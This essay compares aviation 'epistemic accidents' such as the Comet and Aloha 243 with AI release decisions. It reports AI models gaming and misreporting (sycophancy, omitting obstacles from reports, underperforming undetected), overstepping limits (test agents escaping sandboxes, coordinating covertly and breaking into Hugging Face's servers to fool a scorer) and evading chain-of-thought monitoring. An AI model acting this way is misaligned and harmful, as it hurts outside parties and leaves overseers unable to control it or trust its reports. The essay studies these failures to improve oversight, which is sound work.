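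There had been many warnings about the joints. The FAA dates the first report of corrosion in them to 1970, and Boeing stopped building them that way in 1972. In 1987, after cracks had appeared at several joints on aircraft in service, Boeing issued an alert covering all the lengthwise joints, including the one that later failed on flight 243. The FAA made inspections compulsory at only two of them. An FAA employee later testified that these two were the most likely to crack and that the agency had considered how much work the inspections would take.

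Aloha's maintenance was also poor. After the accident, inspectors found bulging skin and popped rivets along the joints of almost every 737 it owned. Fatigue depends mainly on the number of flights, and this aircraft's flights averaged about 24 minutes. Aloha gave its aircraft a major check every 15,000 flying hours, which at that rate was about 38,000 flights. Boeing recommended a check every 20,000 hours, but it had assumed flights about twice as long, so its interval was about 25,000 flights. Before the accident, Boeing had warned Aloha that the airline's most heavily used 737s were deteriorating, but it did not tell the FAA.

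Some people shared Downer's view of the accident, at least partly. The Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* (1989) reports that the board voted 4 to 1 and that the dissenter, Joseph Nall, wanted to spread responsibility across the airline system. Aloha's president said there was substantial evidence that the cracks were undetectable, and pointed out that inspectors had since found similar ones in other ageing 737s. According to the FAA's account, however, the inspections required in 1987 would have revealed cracks at one joint. Downer adds that American accident reports conventionally apportion blame, and that maintenance anywhere looks messy under close examination.

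The belief about the straps partly explains the neglect. The FAA had a special inspection programme for older aircraft, but it left out the thin fuselage skin because the agency assumed any serious damage there would be obvious. Even so, proper inspection of the joints would probably have prevented this accident, and Downer himself calls the case "illustrative more than evidential". But better maintenance at Aloha would not have corrected the false belief, and another airline might have discovered the mistake through a similar accident.

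### The Comet as an epistemic accident

The Comet is in some ways a better example, because almost every expert believed that a strong enough cabin would not fail from fatigue. Even with hindsight, the inquiry's assessors agreed that the company's design had followed what was then good practice.

The false belief also affected how inspectors interpreted what they saw. While building G-ALYP, the aircraft lost off Elba, workers found three cracks in the plates that reinforced the roof openings, the area where the cabin later broke. They drilled a sixteenth-inch hole at the ends to stop the cracks spreading, which was the normal treatment for small cracks, and the chief inspector and the design department approved the repair. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, this would have been right if the stresses had been as low as de Havilland thought, but it was wrong in such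 a highly stressed area. At the inquiry, somebody suggested that the fatal fatigue had begun in these cracks. Whether or not it did, competent people had looked at them and not been alarmed. Turner would call that a missed warning, while Downer would say that the cracks were not yet a warning to anybody who believed the stress figures.

There are three main reasons for doubting that the accident was unforeseeable:

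- **The company knew it was in new territory.** The inquiry report describes de Havilland as going outside the range of previous experience, which is why it tested so much. That knowledge did not point to the window corners, but it was a reason to distrust any rule of thumb drawn from older aircraft.
- **Engineers already knew about wing fatigue.** The wings that had failed early had presumably met the ordinary strength requirements, so there was some evidence that a strong structure could still fail from repeated loads. The Comet's cabin was stronger than the rules demanded, which made the comparison less obvious.
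- **Robert Harper knew that overloading could prolong a test section's life.** He therefore had a specific reason to distrust the 1953 test, though he thought its margin was wide enough.

Hardly anyone doubted de Havilland's belief when the Comet entered service, but the evidence against it grew, and within about a year both the military and the civil authorities were proposing fatigue tests for cabins. There is therefore a good case for calling the decision to start carrying passengers an epistemic mistake. The case is weaker for Harper's reliance on the overloaded section, because he knew about the flaw in the test and underestimated it.

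The Naples accident has the weakest claim to have been unforeseeable. Downer uses the Comet to illustrate how epistemic accidents recur, but his short account leaves out that BOAC stopped its Comet flights after Elba and then resumed them without knowing the cause. His theory does little to excuse that decision. If such accidents tend to recur until somebody corrects the mistaken belief behind them, an unexplained accident to a very new aircraft is a strong reason to keep it on the ground.

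### Surprises that people should expect

A supporter of the reply can accept that nobody foresaw how the Comet's cabin would crack and still say that people should have expected a surprise of that kind. Metal fatigue was notorious for surprises. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reports that when the government's lawyer, Sir Lionel Heald, opened the Comet inquiry, he cited *No Highway*, Nevil Shute's 1948 novel in which a scientist predicts that an airliner will crash because of metal fatigue. The general danger was therefore familiar enough to be the plot of a popular book before the Comet first flew, though this doesn't show that engineers should have suspected the cabin. Fatigue was still surprising engineers decades later, as flight 243 showed.

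Downer's own list of properties helps the supporter's case. If epistemic accidents are more likely in highly innovative systems, then anyone who puts one into use can know that the risk of a hidden flaw is unusually high, without knowing where the flaw is. The passengers on the first jet airliner faced that risk because other people had decided to sell them tickets. That may have been a good decision, but the people who made it knew something relevant to it.

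Something can always go wrong with anything, so the argument becomes trivial again unless the expected surprise is specific enough to suggest a precaution. The warning that an aircraft may have a defect suggests nothing in particular, but the warning that a cabin under 50% more pressure than usual may fatigue in ways our experience does not cover suggests pressurizing a complete cabin until it breaks. De Havilland knew enough by 1951 to give the more specific warning, but it had a plausible reason to think that its strength test had already dealt with the problem.

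Such a test might not have been enough either. Boeing gave the 737 much that the Comet had lacked in 1952, and repeated the loading in its test to twice the design life, but the test did not reveal one way a fuselage can fatigue. Engineers learned from each accident about the mistake behind it. After the Comet accidents, Lord Cohen's assessors thought manufacturers would probably have to test two complete cabins, one for strength and one for fatigue. After flight 243, the NTSB wanted tests to look for cracking at many sites at once.

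### Does this condemn every first flight?

Every aircraft has a first passenger flight, and no amount of testing removes all doubt beforehand. If the chance of an unknown flaw were enough reason not to carry passengers, nobody could ever have carried any. Downer similarly writes that anyone who insists on settling every fact and disagreement first is saying "that we should never fly airplanes".

That objection is weak because an airline has choices besides flying and not flying. It can limit how many people it puts at risk and increase the number only as evidence accumulates. It can begin with crews who understand the risk, then carry freight, then a few passengers on a few aircraft, and stop when something unexplained happens. This does not make the early flights safe, but a hidden flaw will probably hurt fewer people before somebody finds it.

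The stages of a cautious introduction have to match the hazard. BOAC made proving flights for a year before it carried passengers. When G-ALYP made the world's first scheduled jet passenger flight, it had flown 339 hours, or only about 120 flights at its later average of nearly three hours each. It broke up on its 1,290th pressurized flight, so a period of cautious flying many times longer would still have revealed nothing. By April 1954 BOAC's Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours in total, but fleet hours are a poor guide to fatigue, which depends on the number of flights each cabin has made. The Comet needed one complete cabin in a test tank that had always been through far more pressurizations than any aircraft carrying passengers. The test would have put no one at risk, though the company would have lost a cabin.

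Rare failures are harder to find by testing. Suppose a fault appears at random, on average once in every 10,000 uses. A trial of 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of missing it. To be 95% sure that the true rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 uses without a failure. Downer writes in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that the critical systems of modern airliners fail less than once in a billion hours. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would take over 1,100 years to fly a billion hours.

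Downer's account of how the industry got there amounts to staged exposure over several decades. Manufacturers investigated their failures, accepted findings of fault, and kept to much the same design for so long that each lesson remained relevant to the next aircraft. They delayed or gave up attractive new materials and technologies. He calls this a huge management challenge, and contrasts it with the loss of a door plug from a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, which seems to have happened because somebody left out the bolts. He thinks this was not a "rational accident", his later term for an accident that arises from reasonable but mistaken beliefs.

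Much of the reply is therefore right. No manager could have prevented a particular epistemic accident by being more diligent about known risks. But managers decide how far and how fast to depart from familiar designs, and on Downer's account that strongly influences how many such accidents happen.

### What follows for AI models

Downer's examples are aircraft, reactors and bacteria, but his argument about tests also applies to AI. People who write test questions make assumptions about what users will ask and what a dangerous answer looks like. Testing a model apart from any particular use resembles testing bacteria in sterile soil, because the harm may come from how the model interacts with tools, other software or people. A developer could run thousands of such tests competently and still miss a serious defect.

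But AI developers can't as easily use the excuse that Lord Cohen accepted. De Havilland thought it had shown that the cabin was safe, whereas developers of the largest AI models generally admit that they cannot fully verify what a model has learned. If a released model does harm through some unknown defect, the developer may truthfully say that nobody could have predicted that particular behaviour, but not that it had good reason to think the model free of such defects. The reply is therefore stronger for these releases than for the Comet's entry into service, at least as a claim that people knowingly accepted a risk on behalf of others.

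Epistemic accidents can still happen with AI, because developers also rely on narrower beliefs. A company might release a model because it has good evidence that a filter blocks a certain kind of request, then learn that the filter fails in a language nobody thought to test. Whether that accident was epistemic would depend on how obvious the gap was. After the first such failure, leaving languages out of the tests would look much like going back to sterile soil.

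Staged exposure is in some ways easier for AI than for aircraft. A developer can offer a model to a few thousand users, watch what happens and withdraw it within minutes, provided it runs on the developer's own computers. If users have a million conversations with it in a day, a fault that appears in one in 10,000 conversations will appear about 100 times. But the developer has to notice the fault, which can be harder than noticing that an aircraft has broken up, because someone harmed by bad medical advice may never report it.

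Copies of a model are also identical, unlike aircraft of the same type. Comet cabins varied, so the weakest failed first, and people could in principle have taken those failures as a warning about the others. Every copy of a model has the same defect, so words that trigger it in one copy will probably work on all of them. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. Developers also replace their models far more often than manufacturers replace airliners. A lesson about one model may not hold for the next, which makes it hard to build up the kind of experience that made flying safe.

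## AI models released with known gaps in testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness within a year. Each update needed a release decision, in which people with authority choose whether to put a system into use based on the evidence they have at the time. Every few months, an AI developer may face the kind of choice that De Havilland and BOAC faced with the Comet in 1952.

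### How a release decision works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each field, the company is concerned with severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computers. It reaches "Critical" if it could create a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

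The decision goes through five steps:

1. Staff test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses requests, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it.
2. They report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group can ask for more tests, including tests by outsiders.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group judges whether they reduce the danger enough.
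4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing it further or changing the terms, for instance by limiting it to trusted customers.
5. The chief executive, or a delegate, decides.

A committee of OpenAI's board can review a decision to release a model, and the board can reverse it. The advisory group has no veto, since the company's leaders appoint its members and may decide without it. Nobody outside OpenAI has to agree. The Comet at least needed a certificate from a minister, who took advice from a regulator, although some of the regulator's members came from the industry.

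OpenAI also expects its tests to miss things. It treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get the model to do more.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed ordinary ChatGPT updates that spring. Staff ran sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced employees then tried the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. Finally, in an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and staff looked at their ratings, their preferences and how much they used it. OpenAI was also developing tests for false statements and deception, but it used them mainly to track progress and seldom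 to block a launch.

A model could pass all of these checks and still harm people in a way they did not cover. In the same month as the update, OpenAI removed persuasion from the fields in its framework because the risk did not fit its criteria for severe harm. This probably made no difference to GPT-4o, since a chatbot that agrees with people too readily is far less dangerous than a weapon that kills thousands.

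### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could tell that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

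The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good sense. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as endorsing harmful statements. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. The reply, quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, included the line "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". Neither of OpenAI's accounts identifies anyone the update injured, so this is closer to a near miss than to the loss of an aircraft, though a reply like that could hurt someone who really had the disorder.

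#### How training produced the fault

The defect in the model came from reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, OpenAI gives the model a prompt, scores its responses with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects what the model learns.

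The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including updates to memory and the use of fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. The main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.4, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. Training favours the answer with the higher weighted total. The main signal starts with 80% of the weight, and the update combines four changes that each move 10 points of weight from the main signal to user ratings.

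| Version of the model | Weight on main signal | Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| With any one change | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| With all four changes | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Someone who tested the changes one at a time would see the honest answer come out ahead each time, and could reasonably expect the same result with all four combined. Instead, the combined changes teach the model to flatter. OpenAI's changes were more varied than these, and it did test the combined model before launch, but it had no test for flattery.

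The A/B test could have made matters worse, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the company had just added to the training. A model that has learned to win users' approval will tend to do well in a test that measures it. Boeing's fuselage tests had a similar weakness, because the engineers based them on the same theory as the aircraft's design.

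#### What the testers said

OpenAI's formal tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some employees who tried it by hand thought its tone and style had changed, and some said it "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for a while. The company's release process had no test for sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of that process.

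OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold the update back based only on the testers' impressions. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, but later said this was "the wrong call".

The company published two accounts of the incident. In the first, on 29 April, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback in training, so that the model drifted towards supportive but insincere replies. It did not mention the testers or say that anyone had weighed their doubts. In the second, three days later, it described both the reward signals and the launch decision. Someone who had read only the first account might have classed the incident as technical, because most of the evidence for calling it organizational comes from the second.

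#### Was the decision defective?

Whether the decision was defective depends mainly on the evidence OpenAI had or could reasonably have obtained. Its evidence before the launch was fairly weak. A few people disliked something about the model but couldn't say what. We also don't know how often testers feel this way about updates that turn out fine. If they complain about most such updates, a sensible manager would learn to discount the complaints.

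OpenAI could have obtained much stronger evidence. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. A simple test would have been to describe bad plans and false beliefs to the old and new versions and count how often each agreed. Within a week of the rollback, the company promised to add sycophancy tests, so they were evidently feasible. Failing to look for a fault that the company had already named seems to me a clearer mistake than overruling the testers.

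OpenAI could also have easily delayed the release, because it already had a working model. It went back to that model in about a day. De Havilland had no earlier jet airliner for its customers to fly while it tested the Comet. OpenAI didn't mention pressure from rivals in either of its accounts, though companies rarely disclose such pressure. As with the Comet, waiting would have helped only if staff had used the time to find the fault.

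The reply therefore fits this case well, but we still need the technical explanation. The same release process had approved earlier updates, in which the main reward signal limited sycophancy, so explaining why this update went wrong also requires the change in the rewards.

OpenAI said it would refine its training to steer the model away from sycophancy. It also said it would let concerns about behavior, including deception and unreliability, block a launch even when they rested only on testers' judgment and the A/B results looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models before release, and it promised to announce even subtle updates, since it had not proactively announced this one.

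### GPT-6 Astra and its restricted functions

OpenAI knew much more about the dangers of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was its first model to do so.

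OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently. Astra did much better on this version than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. With experts directing it, Astra also broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

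The company chose to release the model with limits instead of releasing everything or withholding it. At first, only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions, and a wider group of defenders would follow through a program called Daybreak Blue. The rest of the model also reached the public in stages. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days. By 5 November, OpenAI's *Safety* page listed a separate product called GPT-6 Cyber.

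These limits had drawbacks for the company. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might wrongly flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, and slow or stop it. OpenAI's willingness to annoy its customers to some extent is a better sign of how seriously it took the risk than its written statements.

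OpenAI's compliance with its own rules is harder to assess. In the 2025 framework, it said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August it paused certain training for two weeks, then went on with smaller-scale work under stricter controls while holding back larger runs. Constantin reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework, eleven days after it had said that Astra might already be Critical. So the people who had to meet the standard for a Critical model seem to have been writing it while they were building one, with a product waiting.

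#### A weakness in the monitoring

OpenAI released Astra knowing that one of its main safeguards had become weaker. The company monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When staff told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being noticed, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected.

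However, the company cited evidence that Astra was less likely to misbehave in the first place. In one test, staff gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets nearby, so a model could try to get the answer by breaking into the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also got about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior.

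If the flags depend partly on reading a model's reasoning, some of the drop could come from a model that reveals less, which makes them weaker evidence than they look. The test with tempting targets avoids this problem by counting what the model tried to do. But OpenAI designed it after its agents had done something similar in July, so it is good evidence that the company had dealt with that failure and weaker evidence about the next one. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, against 59% for its predecessor, so about one in twelve still got past the model itself. The company also had filters outside the model to catch such requests.

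### GPT-6.1 withheld, GPT-6.2 released

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, the day before its annual conference for software developers, it said it would not. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* carries a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave the reasons. GPT-6.1 was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission more often, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

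The model had also become better at finishing long tasks without help. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorized scope and stopping it from giving up when a task got difficult. The defect and the improvement may well have come from the same source, in which case nobody could simply remove the defect and keep the improvement.

This is a counterexample to the idea that commercial developers always release. OpenAI gave up a planned launch, at a convenient time for one, because of tests its own staff had run. In doing so, it roughly kept the promise it made after the GPT-4o update to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. In 2025, however, the only warning was the testers' feeling that something was off, while in 2026 the model had scored badly on alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want. OpenAI has therefore shown that it will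 withhold a model that scores badly, but not whether it would withhold one with good scores because a few testers were uneasy.

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card, in which OpenAI describes the models' safety tests. On most alignment tests the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. They were also easier to trick in some respects, and OpenAI adjusted what they would refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests, and it showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested.

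Leaving out obstacles sounds like a milder form of the dishonesty that had counted against GPT-6.1. Jain said that GPT-6.1 did not quite meet OpenAI's bar but gave no figure for the bar, so it is hard to tell whether GPT-6.2 cleared it comfortably or only just. thezvi credits OpenAI for reporting these problems openly but doubts that its precautions would be enough when they mattered most.

### What the developer knew in each case

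Developers' knowledge before a release can fall into three groups, and the reply fits them to different degrees:

| Release | What the developer knew beforehand | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers had vague doubts; nobody had tested for sycophancy | Released it to everyone, then withdrew it |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Dangerous cyber skills; weaker monitoring | Released it with the strongest functions restricted |
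| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | More deception; acting without permission | Withheld it |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Omissions in reports; better evasion of monitoring | Released it with adjusted refusals and stronger safeguards |

Sometimes a developer sees a warning and decides that other considerations outweigh it. OpenAI did this with the testers' doubts about GPT-4o, and again with the weaker monitoring of GPT-6 Astra. The reply is strongest here, because somebody knew of a particular problem and chose to go ahead. That choice was not necessarily bad. OpenAI had a reasonable case for releasing Astra, with evidence on both sides and restrictions on the worst dangers. If Astra did serious harm while evading the monitors, an inquiry would find the warning in OpenAI's own publication, whereas Lord Cohen had much less evidence of this kind when he considered the Comet's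 cabin.

In other cases nobody looked for a warning that was available. The best example is OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy. De Havilland similarly failed to test a complete cabin, but it had a better excuse because it believed its strength test covered the risk. OpenAI had no comparable reason to think its other tests covered sycophancy, apart from a general trust in user ratings.

Finally, a model might have a fault that no available test would reveal. The reply fits this situation worst, at least as a criticism, because a more careful company would have released the same model. None of the four cases clearly belongs here, but the nearest is models' growing ability to recognize tests. If a model behaves well only because it has noticed it is being tested, the developer can learn little from its good scores about how it will behave with customers, and running more of the same tests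 won't help. The developer still knows this could be happening, as OpenAI says of GPT-6.2, so it can foresee that the tests are unreliable even if it can't foresee the particular misbehavior.

### Can a developer afford to wait?

The reply depends on the people in charge having had a realistic alternative. A policy change at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bears on whether they did. In February 2026 the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

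A sensible argument for this is that a company that stops alone loses money and influence, and protects few people if equally capable rivals carry on. But if every leading developer adopted the same rule and none had a significant lead, none would pause, however poor their safeguards, and each could truthfully say that its own pause would have achieved little.

OpenAI's framework has a related exception that allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stricter than the other developer's. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's change because it concerns the level of safeguards and applies only after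 a rival has released such a model.

Anthropic's change is evidence of what the company thought was feasible in February, but only weak evidence that it could not wait. The new policy does not stop Anthropic from pausing. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report based on one by Axios, says that by November Anthropic had postponed a stage of pre-training to strengthen safety. Pre-training is the early phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

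Rivals' behavior probably matters a good deal when a company decides whether to hold back a model. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict their most capable cyber models to vetted customers. Each company gives up less by doing this when the other two do the same. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 in the month that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX endorsed his view. OpenAI's decision shows that a leading developer can wait, but it came at an unusually easy time to wait. The company also gave up less than the word "scrap" suggests, because GPT-6.2 followed within about seven weeks.

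#### Who should decide?

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit for withholding the model but argues that a private company should not make this decision. His worry fits the framework, which gives the chief executive the final say unless the board steps in, so the company could also decide to release the next model.

An outside decision-maker would remove that conflict of interest but might not close the gaps in the tests. The three bodies that supported the Comet's return to service relied largely on one investigation, in which the manufacturer took part. A regulator that only read OpenAI's reports would likewise depend on the company's testing. It would need to run its own tests, preferably ones based on different assumptions, such as the sycophancy test that OpenAI did not run.

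OpenAI tightened its own process in November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* explains how the company manages risk from training through to release. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, says that the company is introducing safety cases, with stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. OpenAI accepts that this will slow its releases. The Nimrod's manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence prepared their safety case carelessly, so the value of OpenAI's change will depend on whether the people writing its safety cases look for problems or assume that the model is safe.

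Some people inside the companies would go further. Axios interviewed more than two dozen people who knew of the discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Exame's summary, some staff said the next models were harder to control and some might never reach the public. Options under discussion included keeping future models inside the laboratories and stopping the training of more advanced ones. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until people have reliable ways to control them. Neither company has committed to a general halt.

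Anthropic also told Axios that keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the risk. Staff use unreleased models in their own work and test them, often giving them access to tools and networks. In 2026, some AI agents broke into outside systems during tests. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra protected the public from one route to harm, but a company can still hurt outsiders by using a model it never releases.

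## AI agents that broke into outside systems during testing in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line.) Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell, so there was no release decision to criticize. If the reply applies here, it has to be about OpenAI's decisions to run the tests with some safeguards switched off and to restart them after agents had taken control of one of its internal services.

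### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specific flaw and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. It switched off the filters that protect its public products because they would have flagged the test. OpenAI's framework calls for tests of this kind.

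Beginning on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI models, later spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what the agents did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. This share doesn't show that the research model was more inclined to attack, because it also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

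According to the company's own *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July and copied four private collections of code. They also took credentials for several of its other systems, so they could have done more damage. Thomas Wolf, one of Hugging Face's founders, told a conference in Helsinki that the attackers stole no critical data, according to ETN's Finnish report *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

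OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July an alert about its internal network led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July its staff realized that the two companies were probably looking at the same incident.

### What drove the agents

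Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Accounts of the agents' goal have changed. Hugging Face's staff first thought the agents were looking for the test answers in the company's datasets. One of them, Adrien Carreira, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also describes looking up solutions as a main driver. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer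 would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent got its answer, so the attack could not have improved anyone's score. OpenAI also reports this in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis.

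Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of an October article in Fortune, reports an analysis of the scoring rules by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. An agent that could not solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted it had failed or was caught cheating, so it lost nothing by trying to cheat. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the behavior.

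The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognized the attack as outside their task. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for some time, over 90% quickly joined in anyway, partly because they were inclined to help the others. A few refused, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical. We won't." Since copies of the same model behaved differently in the same test, neither the model nor the test made joining the attack inevitable for any one agent.

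OpenAI traced much of the behavior to training. It identified four patterns: reward hacking (getting a reward without doing the task as intended), persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and taking on other agents' goals. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar behavior more likely. Attempts to probe the surrounding system became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

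This is good evidence of a model-level defect, though OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed". Its staff searched old training records for behavior they already knew about and did not report training a comparable model without those rewards. Company decisions may also have helped create the defect. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and part of the research model's training took place while they could do so. If OpenAI had closed the first message board when staff noticed it, the model might not have learned to use one.

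### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI's technical report gives a sequence of events that supports an organizational explanation:

- **12 May:** An agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file.
- **26 May:** Agents gained access to the internet. Around this time an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and going online without permission.
- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to agents that were using the message board during an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
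- **5 July:** After the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the route they had used and rebuilt it.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.
- **8 July:** Agents were on the internet again, within hours.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI largely agrees, though it says in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while in a blog post published the same day it says they "should have".

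The advice of 27 June is understandable, because an agent that scans a network during a hacking test looks much like an agent doing its job, and the staff on call may never have seen one go further. But they did find the message board, and according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July either did not know about it or did not realize what it meant. In Turner's terms, this was a missed warning.

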